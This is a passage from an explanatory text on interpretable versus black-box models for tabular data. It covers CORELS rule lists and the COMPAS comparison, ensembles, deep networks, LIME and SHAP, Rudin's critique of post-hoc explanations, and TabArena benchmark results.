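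Order also affects how readers should interpret a rule. Each rule in a set can be read alone, but the third rule in a list applies only to the people whom the first two did not cover. A reader who quotes that third rule alone may misstate what the model does.

### Finding an optimal rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the lowest share of wrong predictions plus a penalty C for each rule. It works as follows:

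1. Combine the yes-or-no features into candidate conditions, such as "age 18–20 and male."
2. Build lists by adding one rule at a time to the end. For each unfinished list, add the errors its rules have already made to the penalty for its length. If the total is no better than the score of the best complete list, discard the unfinished list and everything that could grow from it.
3. Reject any rule that gives the right answer for less than a share C of the cases, since it can't earn back its penalty.
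4. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, keep only the better one.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to extend. The best complete list is then optimal for the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty.

On criminal records from Florida with about 122 candidate conditions, CORELS examined 28 million unfinished lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. The algorithm usually found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no better one existed.

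A smaller penalty allows longer lists and makes the search much slower. On records of police searches in New York, lowering the penalty C from 0.04 to 0.0025 increased the running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes. The best list grew from 2 rules to between 6 and 10.

### The comparison with COMPAS

The Florida records cover 6,907 people in Broward County whom COMPAS, the secret tool described in the first section, had scored before trial. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. With C = 0.005, CORELS typically produced this list:

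1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 with 2 or 3 prior offenses, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offenses, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Rudin prints a slightly different version, in which the second rule covers ages 21–23. Over ten rounds of testing on held-out people, the CORELS lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. Results varied by almost 2 points from round to round, so the two were effectively tied. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time, since 46% of the people were rearrested.

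Angelino and colleagues conclude that the value of COMPAS to the governments that pay for it is unclear. Rudin adds that COMPAS can require more than 130 pieces of information. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

The result is weaker evidence about complicated models in general. COMPAS is secret, but it may not be complicated. According to Rudin, experts designed it from surveys without any standard machine learning algorithm. The tie therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than three rules in this county, but not that three rules can replace a deep network. The test also reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no by counting 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest, which ignores any difference between a 5 and a 10. And CORELS was trained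 and tested on people from the same county, whereas courts across the country use COMPAS.

ProPublica, a news organization, accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The CORELS lists, which do not use race, show almost the same pattern. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history may explain the pattern, since Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

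ProPublica had also fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the features, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that the linear model was not a faithful explanation, because COMPAS may use different features. Neither argument shows that the scores are fair. Angelino and colleagues say that it is unclear whether their own rule lists are fair, but that people can debate a model more easily when they can see its rules.

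### Where trees and rule lists break down

A small change in the data can produce a very different tree. Suppose that 40 of the lender's 100 borrowers had no savings and 27 of them defaulted, compared with 13 of the 60 who had savings. Splitting on savings gives a weighted impurity of 0.379, slightly worse than the 0.36 for missed payments. The lender then discovers that two supposed defaulters, both with savings and several missed payments, had repaid. Missed payments now give 0.374 and savings 0.355, so savings becomes the root, and every later question divides different groups of loans. If the applicant has savings, a two-leaf tree would have refused her before the correction and would approve her after it.

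Optimal search does not prevent this. With a penalty of 0.01, the two-leaf tree that splits on missed payments scores 0.26 before the correction, and the one that splits on savings scores 0.28. After the correction, they score 0.28 and 0.26 respectively. Many other trees may score almost as well as the optimal one.

The CORELS lists for Florida were fairly stable. In about seven of the ten rounds, the list had the three rules above, and in the rest it had an extra rule for people aged 23–25. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offenses as features, all ten rounds gave the same list. But this is a mild test, because any two rounds shared about 89% of their training data. The lists were also less stable when a smaller penalty allowed longer lists.

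Trees also approximate gradual effects with steps. Suppose the true risk of default rises steadily from 10% for people with no debt to 50% for people whose debt is 80% of their income. A tree with four equal steps predicts 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. It predicts 25% for a borrower whose debt is 39% of income and 35% for one whose debt is 41%, although their true risks are 29.5% and 30.5%. Doubling the number of steps halves the largest error. But if income and credit history also have gradual effects, the tree must repeat its steps on every branch, and four steps for each of the three features require 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves. An additive model needs only three curves with four steps each. Rudin and colleagues suggest additive models for continuous data.

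Adding leaves eventually makes a tree unreadable. A tree that is ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, and 100,000 loans would leave fewer than 100 in each on average. The number of leaves seems to matter more than depth. Babbar and colleagues cite research that found people understood trees with fewer leaves more easily and, among trees with equally many leaves, preferred the deeper ones. Long rule lists have a similar problem, because a reader of the twentieth rule has to remember that the first nineteen did not apply. Averaging the predictions of many trees makes the results more stable and smooths out the steps, but a person has to follow hundreds of trees to understand one prediction.

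## Why ensembles and deep networks are hard to read

A single tree can change completely when the lender corrects two labels. An ensemble combines the outputs of many models, usually trees, so that the coincidences each model has learned partly cancel out. A deep network combines thousands of small weighted sums. In both cases a person can check any one step, but the number of steps and their dependence on each other make the whole computation very hard to follow.

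### Bagging and random forests

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, grows a deep tree on each of many altered copies of the same table, then averages the trees' predictions or takes the label most trees give. To make a copy of the lender's 100 loans, it draws a loan at random 100 times and puts it back after each draw. Some loans appear several times, and about 37 don't appear at all.

In *Lecture 16*, a set of university course notes, Pleiss (2025) derives why this helps. The variance of a prediction measures how much it would change if the lender had trained on a different table of borrowers. If m trees were trained on m independent tables, their average would have 1/m of the variance of one tree. Suppose one tree's estimate of the applicant's risk has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a variance of 400. Averaging 100 independent trees would cut the variance to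 4 and the standard deviation to 2 points.

Bagged trees gain less than this because their training copies overlap, so they share some errors. If the predictions of any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

variance of one tree × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With ρ = 0.5 and 100 trees, the standard deviation falls only from 20 points to about 14, and adding more trees barely lowers it further. With ρ = 0.2, it falls to about 9.

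A random forest lowers the correlation between trees by choosing the feature for each question from a few randomly selected candidates. Pleiss recommends using the square root of the number of features. If the lender has nine features, each question has three candidates, so missed payments are available at the root of only about a third of the trees, and the others have to start with a different feature.

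Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proved an upper limit on a forest's error:

error ≤ ρ × (1 − s²) / s²

Here ρ measures how much the trees tend to be right and wrong about the same cases. The strength s is the share of trees that vote for the right label minus the share that vote for the most common wrong label, averaged over cases. If 80% of the trees are right on average and there are only two labels, s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The limit on the error is then about 36% for ρ = 0.2 and 18% for ρ = 0.1. Breiman thinks the true error is usually well below the limit, but the formula shows that a designer should aim for accurate trees that make different mistakes.

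A forest can be accurate even when its individual trees are often wrong, as long as their mistakes differ enough. Breiman built an artificial dataset with ten labels and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each carrying very little information. Individual trees were wrong about 60% of the time, and a forest of about 2,000 of them was wrong 2.8% of the time. On records of 1,000 German credit applicants, the forest's error was 24.4%, compared with 33.3% for its individual trees. The second comparison somewhat overstates the forest's advantage, because nobody pruned those trees or designed them to work alone.

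### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting trains its trees in sequence, and each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can use several features at once, unlike the trees in an explainable boosting machine.

Suppose the model starts by predicting the overall default rate of 40% for all 100 past borrowers, which is −0.405 in log-odds. The error for each borrower is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.6 for a borrower who defaulted and −0.4 for one who repaid. The first tree puts the 25 borrowers with high debt and at least two missed payments in one leaf. Of these, 20 defaulted, so their average error is (20 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4) / 25 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the simplest version of the method adds 0.04 to their log-odds, which raises their predicted probability to 41%. The method then recalculates every error and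 fits the second tree to the new ones.

After 500 rounds, the prediction is the starting value plus one small correction from each tree. XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, uses the same basic method with many refinements.

Focusing on the remaining errors can backfire when some labels are wrong. Breiman changed 5% of the labels at random and retrained a forest and AdaBoost, an older boosting method that gives more weight to rows it has misclassified. On a breast cancer dataset, the wrong labels raised AdaBoost's error rate by 43% of its original value and the forest's by about 2%. On a dataset about bacteria, the two error rates rose by almost the same percentage.

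### What 500 trees add up to

A tree six questions deep has up to 64 leaves, so 500 such trees have up to 32,000. To reproduce one prediction, the clerk would have to make up to 3,000 comparisons and then add up 500 leaf values. At five seconds each, the comparisons would take about four hours.

Each comparison in a boosted model, such as "Is debt above 40% of income?", is as readable as it is in a single tree, but the debt question may appear hundreds of times, with different cutoffs and after different earlier answers. If the applicant's debt rose from 45% to 50% of income, her prediction would change only in trees with a debt cutoff between those values on the path she follows. Because that path depends on her other features, the debt questions don't combine into a single curve.

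Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation and offered a partial remedy. Each tree is trained on a sample of the data that leaves out some rows. Breiman shuffled the values of one feature among those left-out rows and measured how much the forest's error rose. In data on how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in predicting each member's party. A forest trained on that issue alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as one trained on all 16.

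The ranking was less helpful for a diabetes dataset, where it ranked features 2, 8 and 6 highest, in that order. A forest that used only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered the error to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Feature 8 looked important because the full forest relied on it, but much of its information was already in feature 2.

### Deep networks

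A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. A unit in the lender's first layer might compute

0.5 × missed payments + 0.02 × debt percentage − 0.3 × years of history + 0.1

For the applicant, this gives 1.0 + 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.1 = 0.2, which the unit outputs. With 8 years of history instead of 6, the sum would be −0.4 and the unit would output zero. If negative sums were not replaced with zero, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network would be no more flexible than a linear model.

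A network with 3 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has the following adjustable numbers, or parameters:

| Part | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3 × 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Second layer | 100 × 100 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Output | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Whole network | 10,400 | 201 | 10,601 |

Each training step computes how a small change in each of the 10,601 numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

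One prediction from this network takes 10,400 multiplications, slightly more than a linear model with 10,000 features needs, but each weight in the linear model belongs to a single feature. The invented unit above mixes all three features in a proportion that matches nothing a credit officer would recognize, and the second layer combines 100 such mixtures. The number of parameters makes the network harder to read, but the main difficulty is that single units rarely have one meaning that a person can name.

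Training rewards only a good final answer, so nothing pushes a unit to stand for one thing. A network may also have more properties to record than units, which is a reason to expect units to stand for several. Suppose two units have to record three properties of a text. Property A sets the first unit to 1, property B sets the second to 1, and property C sets both to 1. Someone who looks only at the first unit can't tell A from C. A and B together also look like C, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together.

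This sharing of units is called superposition. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) describe it as an expected result of training highly connected networks that have to represent more properties than they have units. They think attempts to assign a concept to one part of such a network will typically fail. They also argue for different hardware that would keep computations more local, so they have a stake in the problem being hard to solve on existing machines.

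### Tabular foundation models

A newer kind of deep network can make predictions for tables it has never trained on. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one whose classification version has 53 million parameters. Prior Labs trained it only on artificial tables. To create each table, they drew a random graph of causes and effects, generated values that followed the graph with some noise, and chose some columns as features and another as the target. Over many such tables, the network learned to predict missing targets from the rest of the table.

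The lender gives the trained network its whole table of past borrowers, including their labels, along with the applicant's row. The network makes its prediction in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, without changing its parameters. It turns each row into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compares the applicant's embedding with each past borrower's to give that borrower a weight. The prediction is the weighted average of the past borrowers' labels. If three borrowers had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second repaid, the predicted probability of default would be 70%.

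A clerk could list the past borrowers with the largest weights in this last step, but the list wouldn't show why those borrowers count as similar to the applicant, because the weights come from a large network that has already mixed information from across the table into each embedding. By default, the system also averages the results of eight runs, each with the features prepared differently.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, call earlier models of this type "fundamentally opaque." They replace the last layer of one such model with a simple weighted average of past borrowers' outcomes. In one version, a past borrower's weight depends only on the distance between their embedding and the new borrower's. In another, a fixed number of the nearest borrowers receive equal weights. The clerk could then say that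 a prediction came from, for example, five particular loans. A black box still produces the embeddings, so the clerk can check the average but not how the model determined which borrowers were similar.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME, a post-hoc method from 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the black box near that prediction. It creates many variants of the applicant, such as one with 3 missed payments and another with debt of 38%, and records the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a short linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the real applicant. In this formula, each missed payment might add 15 points to the predicted risk for applicants similar to this one.

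The result depends on what counts as close. If the black box's prediction jumps at 40% debt and is flat on either side, variants between 43% and 47% will suggest that debt doesn't matter, while variants between 30% and 60% will suggest that it does. The variants are also random, so two runs can give different coefficients.

SHAP, from 2017, divides a prediction among the features with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Suppose the average prediction is 40% and the applicant's is 75%. For simplicity, suppose also that the model uses only missed payments and debt. Its average prediction is 50% for people with her missed payments and 45% for people with her debt. SHAP adds the two facts in both possible orders and averages each one's contribution:

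| Order | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | +10 | +25 |
| Debt first | +30 | +5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +20 | +15 |

The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, which is 35 points here. The drawback is that the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature, so 20 features have more than a million.

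For trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes SHAP values without going through every combination of features. A leaf at depth six depends on at most six features, so the algorithm can work through the leaves instead. The values for an ensemble are the sum of the values for its trees. Seet and colleagues note that TreeSHAP is exact and efficient even for random forests and XGBoost, while SHAP values for deep networks have to be approximated.

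An exact algorithm computes the Shapley values correctly, but those values may not show how the model works. A second model that adds 20 points for the applicant's missed payments and 15 for her debt, regardless of her other features, would also give her SHAP values of +20 and +15. In the first model, however, most of the increase comes from having both problems together, which the two values don't show. Extensions of SHAP report the joint effect of features separately, but this makes the explanation longer.

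LIME and SHAP were still in use in 2026. Seet and colleagues describe SHAP as common, and Prior Labs connects TabPFN-3 to a program that approximates Shapley values and joint effects. For a table with 200,000 rows and 500 features, the program takes about a second to explain one row, after a change that made it more than 120 times faster. Miftachov and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP may misrepresent how a model reaches its predictions, but they rely on earlier arguments by Rudin and Lipton and don't test this themselves.

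### Mechanistic interpretability

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, apart from special versions such as TreeSHAP. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal numbers to try to work out the algorithm it has learned. A researcher might suspect that a certain group of units in the lender's network records whether debt is high. To test this, she runs the network on the applicant, whose debt is 45%, and on someone whose debt is 10%. She then repeats the applicant's run but replaces the values of those units with the values from the other person's run. If she is right, the network should give the output it would give if the applicant's debt were low. If the test fails for this pair or for others, her account is wrong.

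Changing a network's computation at the place an explanation identifies tests the explanation's faithfulness more directly than comparing outputs does. Superposition makes the right group of units hard to find, and a method that works on one type of network may not work on another. Seet and colleagues (2026) treat a full mechanistic account of a large network as an ideal and control as a more practical goal. For example, activation steering adds chosen numbers to a network's intermediate values while it runs, which can shift its behavior in a predictable direction even if nobody fully understands why.

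### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument concerns explanations that take the form of a second, simpler model:

1. If the explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same model. The lender could throw away the black box and keep the explanation.
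2. A simpler explanation therefore fails to match the black box somewhere.
3. The lender can't be certain whether it is right about a particular applicant.
4. So the lender can't fully trust the explanation, or the black box that it is supposed to justify.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. Given 10,000 applicants, the explanation would be wrong for about 1,000 of them.

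The third step is weaker than it looks if being wrong means giving a different prediction, because the lender can run both models on every applicant and identify the 1,000 affected. The step is much stronger if being wrong means giving the wrong reason, as ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS may have done, because comparing the models' outputs won't reveal the error.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a picture of a dog. Each may correctly show which pixels matter, but neither explains why the network classified the image as a dog. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

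She adds that a lender with a black box and a second model to explain it has two models to troubleshoot. She thinks the lender often gains little from this, because a readable model is frequently just as accurate on tabular data.

### What a partial explanation can answer

One reply is that an explanation can correctly answer a single question about the model without replacing it. If the applicant asks whether she would have been approved with debt of 35%, the lender can change that number and run the black box again. The answer is exact, however complicated the model is. If a regulator asks whether the model uses a person's age directly, the lender can change only the age and compare the outputs. A different output proves that it does. Seeing no difference in a thousand cases is good evidence that it doesn't, though not proof.

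Rudin's argument doesn't refute this, since it starts from the assumption that the explanation is meant to stand in for the whole model. She grants that many post-hoc methods compute useful summaries of a model's predictions, but would rather call them "summaries" or "trends" than explanations. She also mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She says that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this.

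A correct explanation of a decision may still be of limited use. Rudin considers the explanation that a loan applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person, and a loan officer can't use it to decide how to weigh a fact missing from the database, such as a job offer the applicant received yesterday.

The larger limitation is that someone has to think of a pattern before they can test for it. In the pneumonia project, a researcher could have switched the asthma entry for each patient and checked whether the neural network's predicted risk fell, but the researchers were worried about patterns that nobody had thought to look for. SHAP values for every feature might have exposed some of these, but a pattern that depends on several features together would have been easier to miss.

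## How much accuracy interpretable models give up on tabular data

On most tabular datasets, the best interpretable model predicts somewhat worse than the best black box, though the gap varies greatly between datasets. In TabArena, a large public benchmark, the error of additive models is a few percent higher than that of boosted trees, and plain linear models trail by much more. Tabular foundation models pulled well ahead of all three in 2026. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim is narrower than that word suggests, and much of it is compatible with the benchmark results.

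### Rudin's claim and its conditions

Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When data is structured and its features are meaningful by themselves and well prepared, she says, boosted trees, random forests and deep networks often do not perform significantly better than logistic regression or a rule list. She grants that deep learning has a major advantage on images.

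The condition about features is demanding. A lender's raw records are long lists of dated transactions, and someone has to turn them into columns such as "missed payments in the last year." Doing so captures much of the pattern, so a simple sum of the columns may be enough to predict the outcome. A linear model can't learn such a summary from the raw list, but a deep network might.

Rudin also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed table. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretability increases accuracy in such a project because reading the models helps the team notice errors and false assumptions in the data and rebuild the features. Rudin's team gained far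 more this way than by changing algorithms, and its most accurate models at the end were sparse.

This argument has a gap, because a team can use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box that benefits from the same repairs. In the grid project, the readable models still performed better, but that is one project, described by someone who took part in it.

### The FICO competition

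In 2018 FICO held a competition and asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a separate FICO Recognition Prize. The data covered about 10,000 loan applicants and 23 features, such as the percentage of accounts never in arrears. The team's model adds up points within ten small subscales and combines the results into a final score.

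Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, a set of slides, gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive risk model (Rudin's team) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees, the most accurate black box | 73% | not given |
| Two-layer neural network, the black box with the best AUC | not given | 0.80 |
| Six-question model from IBM, winner of the first prize | 71.8% | 0.62 |

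AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. For loan applicants, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

The figures suggest that the additive model is about as accurate as the black boxes. Its 0.8-point lead is too small to show that it is better, since each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 0.4 points even if the test had used all 10,000 applicants. The results also come from the team that built the additive model.

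The features may have helped too. The first one listed, "External Risk Estimate," sounds like a credit score that someone else had already calculated. If so, part of the difficult work was done before any entrant started.

IBM's model comes within 2 points of the additive model on accuracy but is far behind on AUC, so the choice of measure matters a lot. A lender that only approves or refuses loans at one fixed cutoff might accept IBM's shorter model, but one that sets interest rates by risk needs a good ranking and would lose a lot.

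### The Rashomon set

Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed more formally. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a chosen margin ε, the set contains every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε

If boosted trees are wrong about 27% of applicants and the margin is 1 point, the set contains every possible model with an error of 28% or less. The argument then runs as follows:

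1. A finite table can't single out one best model, so many different models fit it almost equally well.
2. If these models are numerous and make varied predictions, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them closely.
3. Those simpler functions are then nearly as accurate, so the Rashomon set contains them too.

Rudin supports the first step by noting that random forests, neural networks and other methods often score about the same on the same dataset, although they compute their answers differently. How far the step holds depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a lender can barely distinguish two models one point apart. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.14 points, and the same difference is clear.

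Noise in the outcomes also enlarges the set, and more data doesn't remove this effect. Suppose a complicated model identifies 95% of borrowers' expected outcomes correctly and a simple one 90%. Then unforeseeable events, such as a sudden illness or an inheritance, reverse the outcome for a random 20% of borrowers. A model that is right about a share a of the expected outcomes is now right about

a × 0.8 + (1 − a) × 0.2

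of the actual ones. This gives 77% for the complicated model and 74% for the simple one, so a gap of 5 points has shrunk to 3. In general, if chance reverses a share q of the outcomes, it multiplies every gap by (1 − 2q). With a margin of 4 points, the simple model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it afterwards. Loans, rearrests and illnesses all involve a good deal of chance, which may be why simple models do well on them.

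The second step is the weakest. Suppose a label depends on whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no features are true, and each of the 1,024 combinations is equally common. More than 10^23 functions get at least 99% of the combinations right, so the Rashomon set is enormous. But a tree needs 1,024 leaves to reproduce the label exactly, and an additive logistic model fitted to these data predicts a probability of 50% for every combination. A large set therefore doesn't have to contain a small tree or an additive model. Real labels rarely follow such a pattern, and Rudin says only that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models. People have to test whether it does for a given table.

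Even when a simple and accurate model exists, finding it may take a long search, as with optimal trees and point scores. Two models in a large Rashomon set that each classify 73% of applicants correctly can also disagree on as many as 54% of them, if they never make the same mistake. Rudin sees a large set as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to read, but that choice may decide whether an applicant near the cutoff gets the loan.

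### How TabArena compares models

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and tables with leaked answers. Each remaining dataset has between 500 and 250,000 training rows and comes from a real prediction task. The task is to predict a label in 38 datasets and a number (regression) in the other 13.

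For methods with adjustable settings, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations. They report results for the default, the best combination (tuned), and a weighted average of several combinations (tuned and ensembled). They repeated each test on 9 different splits of the data, or 30 for small datasets. The error measure is based on AUC for classification with two labels, log-loss for classification with more than two, and the typical size of the errors for regression.

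The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If method A has a rating d points above method B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a win rate of about 91%, and a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. Erickson and colleagues set the scale so that a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000.

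### The leaderboard in October 2026

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reprint the 99-entry leaderboard in *TabAbax* as it stood in October 2026. They work for a company that developed one of the ranked foundation models, so they have an interest in how that model compares with its rivals, but little reason to misreport the older methods. The table below shows selected entries, with win shares calculated from the Elo formula.

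| Method | Place | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1 | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3, a foundation model | 12 | 1,626 | 89% | 11.7% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 25 | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 36 | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | 58 | 1,254 | | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 74 | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
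| Random forest, default settings | 92 | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |
| Linear model | 94 | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The foundation models ran with default settings. The other entries are tuned and ensembled unless the table says otherwise.

The EBM beats the tuned random forest more often than it loses, and it should beat LightGBM on about three datasets in ten. Part of its deficit comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM is rated 1,192 and XGBoost 1,209, so they should each win on about half the datasets.

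The gap between the EBM and boosted trees barely changed between June and October 2026. LightGBM was 161 points ahead of the EBM in the official June figures, which Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces, and 156 points ahead in October. Over the same four months, the EBM's gap to the best single model grew from about 400 points to about 700 because stronger foundation models joined the leaderboard. A comparison between interpretable models and "the best black box" therefore goes out of date quickly, even if the interpretable models don't change.

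The leaderboard has no small decision trees, rule lists or point scores, so it can show how much accuracy is lost by using an additive or linear model, but not by using a list of three rules.

### Wins and their size

Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not on the size of its wins. Suppose method A has an error of 10% on all 51 datasets, while method B has an error of 9.9% on 40 of them and 20% on the other 11. Rated only against each other, B would finish about 224 points above A, although it wins by only 0.1 percentage points and loses by 10.

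Improvability, as defined in evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, is the average percentage by which a method would have to cut its error to match the best method on each dataset. The EBM would have to cut its error by 20.6% on average and LightGBM by 17.1%, so the two are much closer to each other than either is to the best.

Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.800 on a dataset where every method is at its own average distance from the best. If error means the shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1, LightGBM would reach about 0.808, the linear model about 0.760, and Kumo-Tabular about 0.834. Replacing LightGBM with an EBM would therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.008, while replacing it with a linear model would lower it by about 0.048, six times as much.

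LightGBM's lead over the EBM is larger in regression than in classification. In classification it leads by 114 Elo points, which corresponds, by the same calculation, to an error about 3% lower. In regression it leads by 365 points, and its error is 6% to 7% lower. Linear models do especially badly in regression, with a rating of 435. The regression ratings are uncertain because there are only 13 datasets, and the 95% interval for the EBM extends about 190 points below its estimate.

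Averages are also a poor guide to how a method will do on a particular table. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) added an imaginary method to TabArena that ranked sixth on every dataset. It came first overall, because every real method did badly on some datasets. A second imaginary method ranked first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it ranked first on more than half of the datasets, it stayed outside the top ten on four of the five main measures; the exception was based on the harmonic mean of the ranks. A middling position for the EBM could therefore reflect small losses across the datasets, or ties on some and bad failures on others.

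Tschalzev and colleagues also checked which models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on each dataset. Nine of the 27 models were each significantly better than all the others on at least one dataset. This counts against the assumption that many kinds of model always fit a table equally well. However, their test can separate models even when the difference is too small to matter, and more models might count as equals if it allowed a margin of one or two points.

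### Comparisons that focus on interpretable models

Kruschel and colleagues' systematic comparison of additive models reached a conclusion closer to Rudin's. According to Billa and colleagues, the study provides strong evidence against the supposed trade-off and finds that EBMs and IGANN, an additive neural network, are among the additive models that best combine performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues object that it left out other interpretable methods and used a narrow selection of datasets. The study's conclusion can be consistent with TabArena's results, because an additive model can come within a few percent of boosted trees and still consistently rank behind them.

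Billa and colleagues' own benchmark covers 216 real datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for binary classification. It tests nine regression methods and seven classification methods, and four methods appear in both groups. None of them is a black box, so the benchmark can't measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up, but it can help someone who has already decided to use one.

In regression they found a clear and fairly stable order, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. Properties of a dataset, such as how linear its patterns are, also predicted which method would do better. In classification the methods' results overlapped heavily, the best method changed from dataset to dataset, and the properties they measured gave no useful guidance in choosing one.

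A lender predicting default, a classification task, should therefore try several interpretable methods before concluding that interpretability reduces accuracy. If the lender tests only logistic regression, it may blame interpretability for a loss of accuracy that a decision tree would have avoided.

### Gaps on individual datasets

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) give an example of how much this choice matters in *XNNTAB*. They tested logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost on seven public datasets and scored them by macro F1. A label's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the cases with that label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with every label weighted equally, so a model can't do well by ignoring rare labels.

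| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit_g | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the credit data, logistic regression trails XGBoost by 0.015, which may be chance with 1,000 rows. On the car data it trails by 0.616, but a decision tree trails by only 0.042. Every feature in the car data is categorical, and the label probably depends on combinations of features, which a tree can represent but logistic regression can't when it only sums the features' separate effects. The gap between XGBoost and the better of the two interpretable models is below 0.05 on five of the seven datasets.

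The tree still trails by a wide margin on Covertype (0.098) and Gesture (0.190). Its Covertype score may overstate how accurate an interpretable model can be, because a tree fitted to half a million rows can have thousands of leaves. All three datasets on which logistic regression does very poorly have more than two labels, while Rudin's main examples, credit and rearrest, have two.

### Models that try to avoid the loss

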